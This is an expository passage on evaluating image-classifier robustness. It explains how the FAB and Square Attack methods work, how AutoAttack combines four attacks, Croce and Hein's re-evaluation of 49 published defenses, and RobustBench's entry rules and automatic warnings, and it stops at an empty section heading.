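Xiao and colleagues knew that defenses based on masked gradients can be more vulnerable to black-box attacks than to white-box ones, so they also tried transfer attacks. An adversarially trained k-WTA network with a smaller architecture, ResNet-18, kept 50.7% accuracy under white-box attacks, 67.2% on examples made on an independently trained copy, and 79.2% on examples made on an ordinary ReLU network. Because the white-box attacks were stronger, Xiao and colleagues saw no sign of gradient masking.

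This check is limited because transfer attacks are weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that two networks with the same architecture can develop different internal representations if they start from different random weights. It estimates that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Its main criticism of the original evaluation is that it included no attack that queries the network itself. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the transfer test weak and not adapted to the defense. Xiao and colleagues had mentioned query-based attacks but considered them less effective than gradient-based ones.

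### How FAB looks for the nearest error

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which searches for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. APGD instead searches for any error within a fixed ε.

Let c be the correct class, l a wrong class, and xᵢ the current image. The decision boundary between the two classes consists of the images for which their logits f_c and f_l are equal. This boundary is curved, so FAB uses the gradients at xᵢ to replace it with a flat surface, the set of points z where

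f_l(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) + ⟨∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ), z − xᵢ⟩ = 0.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The l-infinity distance from xᵢ to this surface is the gap between the logits divided by the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient difference. The untargeted version of FAB computes this distance for every wrong class and chooses the nearest surface.

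FAB then projects xᵢ onto the surface by finding the closest point on it that is also a valid image. For example, an image might have two pixels, 0.50 and 0.99, with a wrong class trailing the correct one by 0.06. Raising the first pixel closes this gap at a rate of 1, and raising the second at a rate of 2. With no limit on pixel values, raising both by 0.02 would be enough, since 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.06. But the second pixel can rise by only 0.01 before it reaches 1. That closes 0.02 of the gap, so the first pixel has to rise by 0.04, and the projection is (0.54, 1.00). DeepFool, an earlier attack based on the same linear approximation, would compute (0.52, 1.01) and clip it to (0.52, 1.00), which falls short of the surface.

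A search that only projected from one point to the next could drift away from the original image. To prevent this, FAB also projects the original image x₀ onto the same surface and mixes the two results. Let δ be the change from xᵢ to its projection and δ₀ the change from x₀ to its projection. The next image is

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( (1 − α)(xᵢ + 1.05δ) + α(x₀ + 1.05δ₀) ),

α = min( ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), 0.1 ),

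where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ under the chosen distance. The factor 1.05 makes each step slightly too long, which helps the search cross the true boundary. The weight α on the original image is at most 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. Keeping it small makes sense because the flat surface is accurate only near xᵢ, and the original image may be some way off.

If the classifier gets the new image wrong, FAB saves the image if it is closer to the original than any earlier misclassified image. FAB then moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues from there. By repeating these steps, it can move along the boundary and find smaller and smaller changes that still fool the classifier.

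After the last iteration, FAB takes three more steps along the line between the original and the best adversarial example x*. Write g for the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, so that g is negative at x₀ and positive at x*. If g were linear, it would reach zero at

x* − (x* − x₀) · g(x*) / (g(x*) − g(x₀)).

(The published formula has a plus sign in the denominator, apparently a misprint.) FAB evaluates the classifier at this point, replaces the end of the line where g has the same sign with the new point, and repeats.

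FAB's results therefore lie on or very near the boundary, where the two classes' logits are almost equal. Going deeper into the wrong class would make the change larger than necessary. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their standard test for randomized classifiers because a small variation in the classifier would probably undo the error. The same closeness to the boundary is a weakness when the target of a transfer attack differs from the surrogate.

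### The targeted version

Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at every iteration, so its computing time and memory grow with the number of classes and the size of the images. An iteration requires ten gradients of 3,072 entries each on CIFAR-10, a hundred of the same size on CIFAR-100, and a thousand larger ones on ImageNet.

The targeted version fixes one wrong class t for a whole run and considers only the boundary between t and the correct class. It needs only the gradient of f_t − f_c, no matter how many classes there are. AutoAttack runs it against the same nine classes as targeted DLR, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of classes either. Any wrong answer counts as a success, even if it isn't t.

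Fixing the target class reduces FAB's computation and, on CIFAR-10, usually made the attack stronger. Targeted FAB gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted FAB with five restarts on 29 of 32 networks, by up to 4.71 points. On MNIST, the untargeted version was better on eight of nine networks. Neither version succeeded on any image against the k-WTA network.

### What FAB adds to APGD, and where it fails

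FAB has no step size to tune and, like the DLR loss, gives the same result when the logits are rescaled. Croce and Hein tested this on the Pang network, where PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million before running PGD reduced this to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB left 0.3% accuracy without any rescaling.

Because FAB minimizes the change, one run also gives robust accuracy at every ε. The tester counts how many of the changes FAB found are smaller than each ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each value. Croce and Hein compared the two, with 100 restarts each, on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five values of ε. Under l-infinity limits, average robust accuracy was 45.47% with FAB and 46.07% with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The gap was wider under l2 limits, at 35.57% with FAB and 44.94% with PGD. With DeepFool, the averages were 58.81%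 under l-infinity and 56.10% under l2.

APGD with targeted DLR beat FAB on most CIFAR-10 networks in the AutoAttack study. Targeted FAB was the strongest single attack on five of the networks, by at most 2.42 points. FAB also succeeds on different images. On one of the five networks, accuracy was 31.19% under FAB, 33.61% under targeted DLR, and 29.35% under all four attacks together.

The k-WTA network was FAB's worst failure, 59 points behind Square Attack. Croce and Hein attribute APGD's poor result there to the network's discontinuity, but do not explain why FAB found no adversarial examples. A likely reason is that FAB uses the gradient to set the length of each step as well as its direction. If the gradient comes from a continuous piece of the network's function much smaller than ε, the estimated distance to the decision boundary could be far too short or far too long. APGD uses only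 the gradient's signs and starts with steps of 2ε, so it visits many different pieces and keeps the best point it finds. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that during a 400-step PGD attack on a k-WTA network, the loss fluctuated wildly and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. It is still surprising that FAB did not find even one this way.

### How Square Attack works

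*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) bases its attack on random search, an optimization method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. The attack tries to reduce the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, or the CW loss with its sign reversed. To save queries, it stops as soon as the margin is negative.

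The l-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts each color channel up or down at random by the full ε. Convolutional networks, the most common type for images, are especially sensitive to such stripes. On one ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, successful attacks took a median of one query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

At each later query, the attack chooses a square at a random position. For each color channel, it either adds 2ε to every pixel in the square or subtracts 2ε from every pixel, then clips the result to within ε of the original and to valid pixel values. Almost every pixel value therefore stays at an edge of its allowed range. Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful l-infinity changes usually lie at these edges.

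Suppose a gray image of four by four pixels has the value 100 everywhere, and ε is 8 levels. After the stripes, every row is 108, 92, 92, 108, and the network gives the correct class a score of 5.0 and the best wrong class 3.0, a margin of 2.0. The attack then picks the square in the first two columns of the two middle rows, and the random sign is plus. Adding 16 turns 108 into 124, which clips back to 108, and turns 92 into 108, so the two middle rows become 108, 108, 92, 108. If the new scores are 4.6 and 3.4, the margin has fallen to 1.2 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square raises the margin to 1.5, the attack discards it and tries another from the same point.

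The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD reduces its step size. The area starts at a fraction p of the image and halves at set points, and the side is √p times the image's width, rounded to a whole number. AutoAttack starts at p = 0.8, which gives these sizes on a CIFAR-10 image:

| Queries | Fraction of the image | Side of the square, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 0.4 | 20 |
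| 51–200 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 0.0125 | 4 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed this schedule for 10,000 queries, with further halvings at 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack does not compress the schedule to fit its 5,000 queries, so it never reaches the smallest squares.

Under an l2 limit, the attack cannot change each pixel independently because all changes share one budget. It therefore picks two windows, erases the existing change in one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in the other.

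### Why squares

A convolutional network's first layer slides small square filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly to a change that covers its whole window, so a good shape contains as many complete windows as possible. Suppose the attack may change 36 pixels and the filters are three by three. A six-by-six square contains 16 complete windows, a four-by-nine rectangle 14, and a three-by-twelve rectangle 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for any area, shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most complete windows.

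Their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network support this. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Arranging the pixels in a square reduced the average to 153, and giving each color channel a single sign across the square reduced it to 73. Replacing the starting stripes with random noise raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

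The Square Attack paper also proves that a variant of the method, with independent signs, converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof assumes a smooth function and no limit on the change, so it does not cover the k-WTA network. But the attack doesn't need smoothness to make progress, because it compares the margin at two images and is unaffected by jumps between them.

### How much Square Attack finds when gradients fail

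Square Attack did far better than APGD on the k-WTA network, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Carlini and colleagues list. But 5,000 queries were too few to show how weak the defense was. When Croce and Hein allowed 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The true figure may be close to zero, since an attack designed for k-WTA reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 version to 0.16%. AutoAttack correctly showed that the defense had failed, but its accuracy estimate of 18.50% was still much too high.

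Square Attack can also replace many PGD restarts. Clean Logit Pairing, another defense that misleads gradient attacks, kept 62.4% accuracy on MNIST under a single run of PGD and 4.1% under PGD with 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 6.1%.

It was the strongest component of AutoAttack on MNIST in general. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, and Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy on eight of them. On the ninth, both Square Attack and APGD with targeted DLR left 0.00%. These are the results, in percent, for five of the nine:

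| MNIST network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a verified bound of 93.32% | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 |
| TRADES | 93.60 | 93.58 | 94.62 | 92.97 |
| MMA | 94.58 | 94.62 | 95.37 | 91.42 |
| Atzmon | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 |
| Mądry | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 |

Square Attack beat the next best attack by 0.61 to 5.56 points across the eight networks. Adding the other three attacks to it lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points on each. One possible explanation is that the limit of ε = 0.3 lets an attack change each pixel by almost a third of its range, and the gradient at the starting point may contain little information about images that far away.

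On other datasets, Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four, because its few thousand random guesses are less effective than gradients when gradients are useful. It left 46.8% accuracy on an ImageNet network that APGD with targeted DLR reduced to 27.7%. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness, it was typically more than ten points behind. In an extreme case, one CIFAR-10 network kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack and 58.13% under FAB, but only 0.53% under APGD with targeted DLR.

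Random search also needs consistent scores, because a useless square can look like an improvement if the classifier's scores vary from one run to the next. For randomized classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged the margin over 20 runs per square and cut the number of squares to 1,000 to save time. On one such classifier, this version of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 78.61%, while APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 48.81%. AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers omits Square Attack and, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), contains only gradient attacks, which can fail if the classifier also masks its gradients.

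## The 2020 re-evaluation of 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without a random component, from papers published mostly in 2019 and 2020. Of these networks, 36 classify CIFAR-10 images, nine MNIST, two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet. Forty-three of the defenses target l-infinity changes and six target l2 changes. The defenses' creators had put 42 of the networks online and sent Croce and Hein four more. Croce and Hein trained the other three from published code. Some researchers did not reply or had nothing to share, so the sample leans toward those willing to have their work checked.

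### How the four attacks run together

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order. The last column of this table gives the approximate number of passes for an image on which all four fail. A pass is one calculation of either the logits or the gradient.

| Attack | Runs | Length of each run | Passes per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 1,800 |
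| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

APGD needs two passes per step. The figure for FAB is derived from the average compute use reported in *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025), a study of AutoAttack's components from the University of Cagliari.

Few images need the full number of passes, because the program keeps a list of images that are still unbroken and runs each attack only on those. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack never enter the list. Each attack starts from the original images and removes the ones it breaks from the list. Melis and colleagues' measurements fit this design. On a network with 67.8% robust accuracy, adding Square Attack raised the average number of passes per image by 3,393, which is almost exactly 67.8% of 5,000.

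A weak network therefore takes much less computation to test than a strong one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured an average of 192 passes per image on a network with no robustness and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. The order of the attacks changes the amount of computation but, apart from small random effects, not the final figure. It also affects how many successes are attributed to each attack, since a later attack can only break images that the earlier ones missed.

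### Counting image by image

Croce and Hein also reported the results of running each attack alone on all the test images. One of the clearest examples is a CIFAR-10 network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2019). It classifies 92.82% of unaltered images correctly, and the paper reported 66.9% robust accuracy.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 69.62% |
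| APGD, targeted DLR | 29.73% |
| FAB, targeted | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 66.77% |
| All four | 26.93% |

On one network, FAB left 2,910 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images unbroken, and the other attacks broke 217 of those, leaving 2,693. This gain of 2.17 percentage points over the best single attack is the largest for any of the 49 networks. On all but five, the gain is about one point or less.

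The ensemble is useful mainly because a tester does not know in advance which attack will work. Someone who tried only APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack on this network would have measured 70% and 67%. Two very different methods would have given similar results, both about 40 points too high.

### Old and new figures

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The median drop was 3.92 percentage points. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 networks, 11 of which came from papers accepted at leading conferences, and larger than 30 points for eight.

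Five of the eight largest drops left the model with about 1% robust accuracy or less. The largest was on an MNIST network, which fell from 64.25% to zero, but this was one of three networks that Croce and Hein had to train themselves, so it may differ from the original. The smallest drops mean little because some papers had tested only a subset of the images, and with 1,000 images a difference of a point or two can arise by chance.

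The exception was a network from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the paper, a difference of three images in 10,000. Qin and colleagues used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900, plus the queries of Square Attack.

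The new figures also changed which defenses looked best. The five highest published figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 came from *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (Zhang and Xu, 2020), the two networks in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), and a 2019 paper by Zhang and Wang on feature scattering. The table compares these five models with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

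| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Unlabeled data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

Four of the five were less robust than the Mądry network, which they had seemed to beat by 11 to 22 points. Their published robust accuracies are all slightly lower than those measured by APGD with cross-entropy, so the original evaluations were not careless by that standard. The main problem was the loss, since APGD with targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 38% or less on all four. The fifth, trained with unlabeled data, remained more robust than the Mądry network. Croce and Hein count extra training data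 as one of the few real advances among the defenses they tested.

### How each attack performed

This table shows the results of each of the four attacks on the 49 networks. The last column gives each attack's largest gap from the best single attack.

| Attack | Beat the published figure | Strongest of the four, including ties | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 30 | 0 | 89.5 points |
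| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | 35 | 11.9 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 6 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 16 | 10 | 88.5 points |

These counts come from Croce and Hein's detailed results. Their text gives 21 instead of 30 for cross-entropy and 17 instead of 16 for Square Attack, and it puts Square Attack's largest shortfall at 70 points. That figure excludes a CIFAR-10 network, tested at ε = 0.02, whose accuracy was 88.55% under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD with targeted DLR.

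Targeted DLR is the most reliable of the four attacks. Its worst case was the k-WTA network, where Square Attack did better. Cross-entropy was never the strongest, and its worst case was the Pang network with the vanishing gradients. Square Attack beat 16 of the published figures, including all nine for MNIST.

### How close the estimate is to the truth

The drops show that the old robustness figures were too high, but the new ones could also be too high. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack gives the tester no way to tell whether they are, because a high result may come from either a strong defense or a weak attack.

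One of the MNIST networks has a proven lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, which allows a direct check of AutoAttack's result. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of 10,000 images. The designers' own attack reduced accuracy only to 96.38%, which would put that limit at 306. Square Attack alone came within one image of AutoAttack's result, so the check is good evidence for Square Attack on MNIST but weak evidence for APGD on CIFAR-10.

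Proofs like this are rarely possible because they have to cover every allowed input at once. A common method is to calculate the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose two pixel values, a and b, can each move by 0.1 in either direction. A unit that computes a + b can move by 0.2, and so can a unit that computes a − b. If the next layer adds these two units, the method gives 0.4 as the most the sum can move, because it treats the units as independent even though both depend on the same pixels. The sum is actually 2a, which can move by only 0.2.

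This excess builds up from layer to layer, so in a large network with ordinary training, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. Designers can train a network to keep these ranges narrow, but in 2020 such networks could not compete with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large ε, according to Croce and Hein. More exact methods are too slow for large networks.

For most networks, then, the only way to check AutoAttack's result is to run a different attack, and such checks have had mixed results. Qin and colleagues' much longer attack came within three images of AutoAttack's result. But on the k-WTA network, AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% robust accuracy was probably far too high. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defenses, with about a tenth of the iterations.

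Scionis and colleagues compared attacks more systematically. They collected attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest change that causes an error, and added a version of APGD adapted to the same goal. They used 17 networks to decide how to divide a fixed number of passes among these attacks, always giving more to the attack that gained the most per pass. They then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other networks, with 1,000 images each and 12,000 passes per image.

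AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points at its usual l-infinity limits, while the new ensemble was stronger by an average of 1.5 points at AutoAttack's usual l2 limits. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble.

However, none of those 13 networks had been designed to resist l2 changes. Twelve were trained against l-infinity changes, and one against changes to a small number of pixels. Of the 17 networks used to build the ensembles, five were trained against l2 changes, one of them against other kinds of change as well, and on those five the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points. AutoAttack's l2 estimates therefore seem to be loose mainly for networks that were not trained against l2 changes. The agreement elsewhere offers only limited reassurance, because every attack in the new ensembles uses gradients,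 and a network that masks its gradients could cause them all to overestimate its robustness.

This evidence supports Croce and Hein's modest claim that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defense. They make this claim because AutoAttack performed well, without tuning, on every network they tried.

### Which attacks are needed

Melis and colleagues tested whether all four attacks are worth running. They added the attacks one at a time, in AutoAttack's usual order, against three robust CIFAR-10 networks and one k-WTA network, using 1,000 images. These are their l-infinity results for the most robust network and the k-WTA network. They published attack success rates, which appear to include images that the network misclassifies without an attack, so the accuracies here are 100% minus those rates.

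| Attacks so far | Robust network | Average passes | k-WTA network | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 35.7% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% | 1,440 | 24.4% | 629 |
| + FAB, targeted | 67.8% | 3,290 | 24.4% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust network, FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the passes and broke no more images. The results were almost the same on the other two robust networks, with at most one more broken image in 1,000. Starting from a random point and averaging gradients over several runs also made little difference. On the k-WTA network, FAB again broke no more images, but Square Attack broke another 109.

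Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and using the full ensemble only when the tester suspects gradient masking. The 2020 results support the first recommendation. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, APGD with targeted DLR left robust accuracy at most 0.24 points higher than the full ensemble did. But the gap was 5.57 points on one MNIST network and 2.80 points on the second bilateral training network.

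The second half is harder to follow, since Square Attack is one of the main ways to discover gradient masking. A tester who skips it because nothing looks suspicious may miss evidence of masking. One compromise would be to run Square Attack on a few hundred of the images that survive APGD. If it breaks more than a handful, the full test is worth running.

FAB was run only on images that both APGD attacks had failed to break, so the table shows what it adds to them, not how strong it is on its own. If FAB had run first, the later attacks might have seemed less important.

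### A recent case where the attacks disagree

The four attacks still give very different results on new networks. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied face-recognition networks with defenses against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. They ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network to see whether the privacy defenses made the networks easier to fool.

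The table shows four of their results, all for the same architecture. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs. NegLS is a defense that suppresses the gradients used for model inversion, and MID limits how much information about the image reaches the network's output.

| Network | ε | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
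| FaceScrub, NegLS | 0.031 | 78.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| FaceScrub, MID | 0.031 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 16.9% | 88.8% | 0% |
| CelebA, MID | 0.00001 | 72.9% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 57.4% |
| CelebA, no defense | 0.00001 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 81.8% |

As with the Pang network, attacks using cross-entropy failed on the NegLS network, while targeted DLR fooled the network on every image. Accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 78.4% at ε = 0.0025 and 78.2% at ε = 0.031. The attack gained almost nothing from a perturbation limit twelve times as large, so it was not following a useful gradient. A test using only cross-entropy would have made this network look very robust.

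The result for the CelebA network with MID is stranger. An ε of 0.00001 is about one four-hundredth of a single brightness level, and changes that small have almost no effect on the undefended network. With MID, each attack alone leaves 72% to 73% accuracy, but together they leave only 57.4%. The attacks must be breaking largely different images, which is odd because none of them can change an image by a meaningful amount.

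A likely explanation is that this defense makes the network's answers vary from one run to the next. The network is 80.2% accurate without an attack. If a tenth of its correct answers turned wrong by chance during each attack, its accuracy would be 72% after one attack and about 53% after four. The real figure would be somewhat higher if chance errors were more common on some images than on others. Varying scores would also explain why the FaceScrub network with MID kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack, while the undefended version kept only 0.2%.

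If this explanation is right, 57.4% is too low. AutoAttack removes an image from its list after one misclassification, even if the network would have classified it correctly on the next try, so each additional attack is another opportunity for a random error to count against the network. The rule that an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy assumes that the network always classifies the same image the same way. Torp and colleagues used the combined figures to estimate how much robustness a network loses in gaining privacy, and these random errors would make the MID networks look less robust than they are.

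## RobustBench: AutoAttack as the standard test

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as the standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it in the paper *RobustBench* in October 2020. It grew out of a list of results that Croce and Hein kept next to AutoAttack's code. The team now maintains only the RobustBench ranking, according to a copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, an entry in an index of open-source software.

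Earlier contests to compare defenses, held in 2017 and 2018, had fixed deadlines, so they captured only the best defenses at the time. The RobustML site collected claims about defenses and outside tests of them, but it ran no attack of its own, and too few outsiders sent in results. RobustBench runs the same attack on every model and has no closing date.

Four tracks in the ranking test models against adversarial attacks. Two use CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limits of 8/255 (l-infinity) and 0.5 (l2). The others use CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255, both under l-infinity. Separate tracks measure average accuracy on images degraded by ordinary effects such as fog rather than by an attack.

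To enter a model, its creators must publish a paper about it and send the trained network to the RobustBench team, who run AutoAttack themselves. The team can temporarily list a model without its network, but marks the result as unverified.

With the creators' permission, many of the networks are also shared in a collection called the Model Zoo, and anyone can load one with two lines of code. This helps people who design attacks as well as those who design defenses. Many attack designers had tested new attacks on only two well-known networks, those of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES. Croce and colleagues point out that on the Mądry network, the strongest known attack beat the second strongest by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. A new attack could win by that margin if it were tuned slightly to that one network. Researchers have since also used the collection as a source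 of surrogates for transfer attacks.

### The three entry rules

RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. Its first rule is that a model's gradients must generally be nonzero. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. All values from 88 to 103 become 96, so raising a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, and the gradient is zero. Raising it to 104 would change the rounded value to 112, but PGD never makes that change because it relies on the gradient to choose which way to move the pixel.

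An attacker can get around this by treating the rounding as if it did nothing, but only when computing the gradient. This method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. But the attacker has to choose a suitable replacement for each defense, and that choice is hard to standardize. Attacks that don't use gradients can still be run, but they are usually weaker. The rule seems to exclude little of value, since Croce and colleagues knew of no defense that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

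The second rule requires a model to give the same output every time it processes the same image. If the output can change, robust accuracy needs a different definition. Randomness also makes the attacker's gradients noisy, and averaging them over several runs often helps but is not always enough. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can bring real, and even provable, robustness, so this rule excludes some good defenses along with bad ones.

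The third rule bans models that run an optimization while classifying an image. A model might, for example, adjust each image in many small steps before classifying it. A gradient attack would have to trace the effect of each pixel through all those steps, which takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. Attackers usually have to build a combination of losses by hand for such a defense.

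Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the ranking, and promise to relax them if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded types of defense. They preferred trustworthy figures to a ranking open to every defense. But the rules don't guarantee trustworthy figures. The k-WTA network, whose output jumps as the image changes, satisfies all three rules, yet AutoAttack overstated its robustness.

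### When another attack does better

Each entry lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. Anyone can submit a result from a different attack. The ranking uses the best known figure because each result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the closest to it. This works without deciding which attack is better in general.

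A copy of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity ranking from 2024 shows how often this matters. It survives in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that uses the ranking as a test question for a language model. Of the 94 defended models in it, 14 have a best known figure below AutoAttack's:

| Models | Attack behind the lower figure | Reduction in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 adversarially trained networks | AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, another white-box attack | 0.01 to 0.13 points |
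| MixedNUTS, a mixture of networks | Adaptive AutoAttack | 0.37 points |
| SODEF | AutoAttack plus APGD by transfer | 7.08 points |
| k-WTA | APGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack | 11.10 points |

For most of these models, the second figure makes almost no difference. But SODEF would have ranked first overall with AutoAttack's 71.28%, ahead of a network with 71.07%, and the transfer attack reduced it to 64.20% and twelfth place. The k-WTA network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% but stayed in 90th place, because the models ranked near it have widely spaced scores.

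The second figure reflects only the attacks that people report. Qin and colleagues' own attack had lowered their network's accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did, but the 2024 copy gives AutoAttack's 52.84% in both columns.

The same copy also provides a check on AutoAttack itself. One CIFAR-10 network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. The comparable check in the 2020 study used handwritten digits, where most of AutoAttack's success came from Square Attack. But the CIFAR-10 network is small, with five layers and only 44.73% accuracy on unaltered images, so its result is weak evidence of how AutoAttack performs on the large networks at the top of the leaderboard.

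Croce and colleagues also said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without tunable settings consistently beat it on many models with a similar amount of computation. AutoAttack was still the standard in July 2026.

### Automatic warnings

In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for cases in which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The checks print warnings but don't change the measured accuracy.

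| Check | What it detects | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Outputs that vary when the model processes the same images again | Gradients are noisy, and chance errors count as successful attacks |
| Output range | Probabilities where AutoAttack expects logits | The DLR loss can lose its gradient |
| Dynamic defense | Optimization while classifying | Gradients may be unavailable or misleading |
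| Zero gradients | Images at which the gradient is zero | APGD and FAB have no direction to follow |
| Square Attack | A further drop of more than 0.2 points when Square Attack runs after the white-box attacks | The gradients may be masked |

The randomness, dynamic-defense and zero-gradient checks correspond to the three entry rules. The output-range check catches cases where the tester may have mistakenly left the softmax function on the end of the network. In the earlier example with logits of 1000, 800 and 200, softmax outputs 1, 0 and 0 in single precision. The DLR loss is then −1 and its gradient is zero, because the smaller softmax outputs underflow before the scale of the logits is cancelled in the loss.

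In a copy of AutoAttack's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, the program checks randomness, output range and dynamic behavior on the first batch of original images, before it attacks anything. A defense that behaves differently only on altered images could therefore pass these checks. The program skips the randomness check when the tester has chosen the version for randomized models. If chance errors explain the odd results that Torp and colleagues found for their MID networks, the randomness check should have raised a warning.

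The Square Attack check came from results on the k-WTA network, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished. The threshold for a warning is far lower. Square Attack only has to fool the network on 21 more images out of 10,000, so some warnings will be false alarms. On the MNIST network with a proven bound, Square Attack alone beat the best white-box attack by 0.91 points, which would probably have triggered the warning even though AutoAttack's estimate was very close to the truth.

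A missing warning is also weak evidence of reliability, because the check compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks and gives no warning if both fail. The 2024 copy of the ranking marks only SODEF and k-WTA as potentially unreliable. It lists the status of another 31 defended models, about a third of the ranking, as unknown.

### The ranking in 2026

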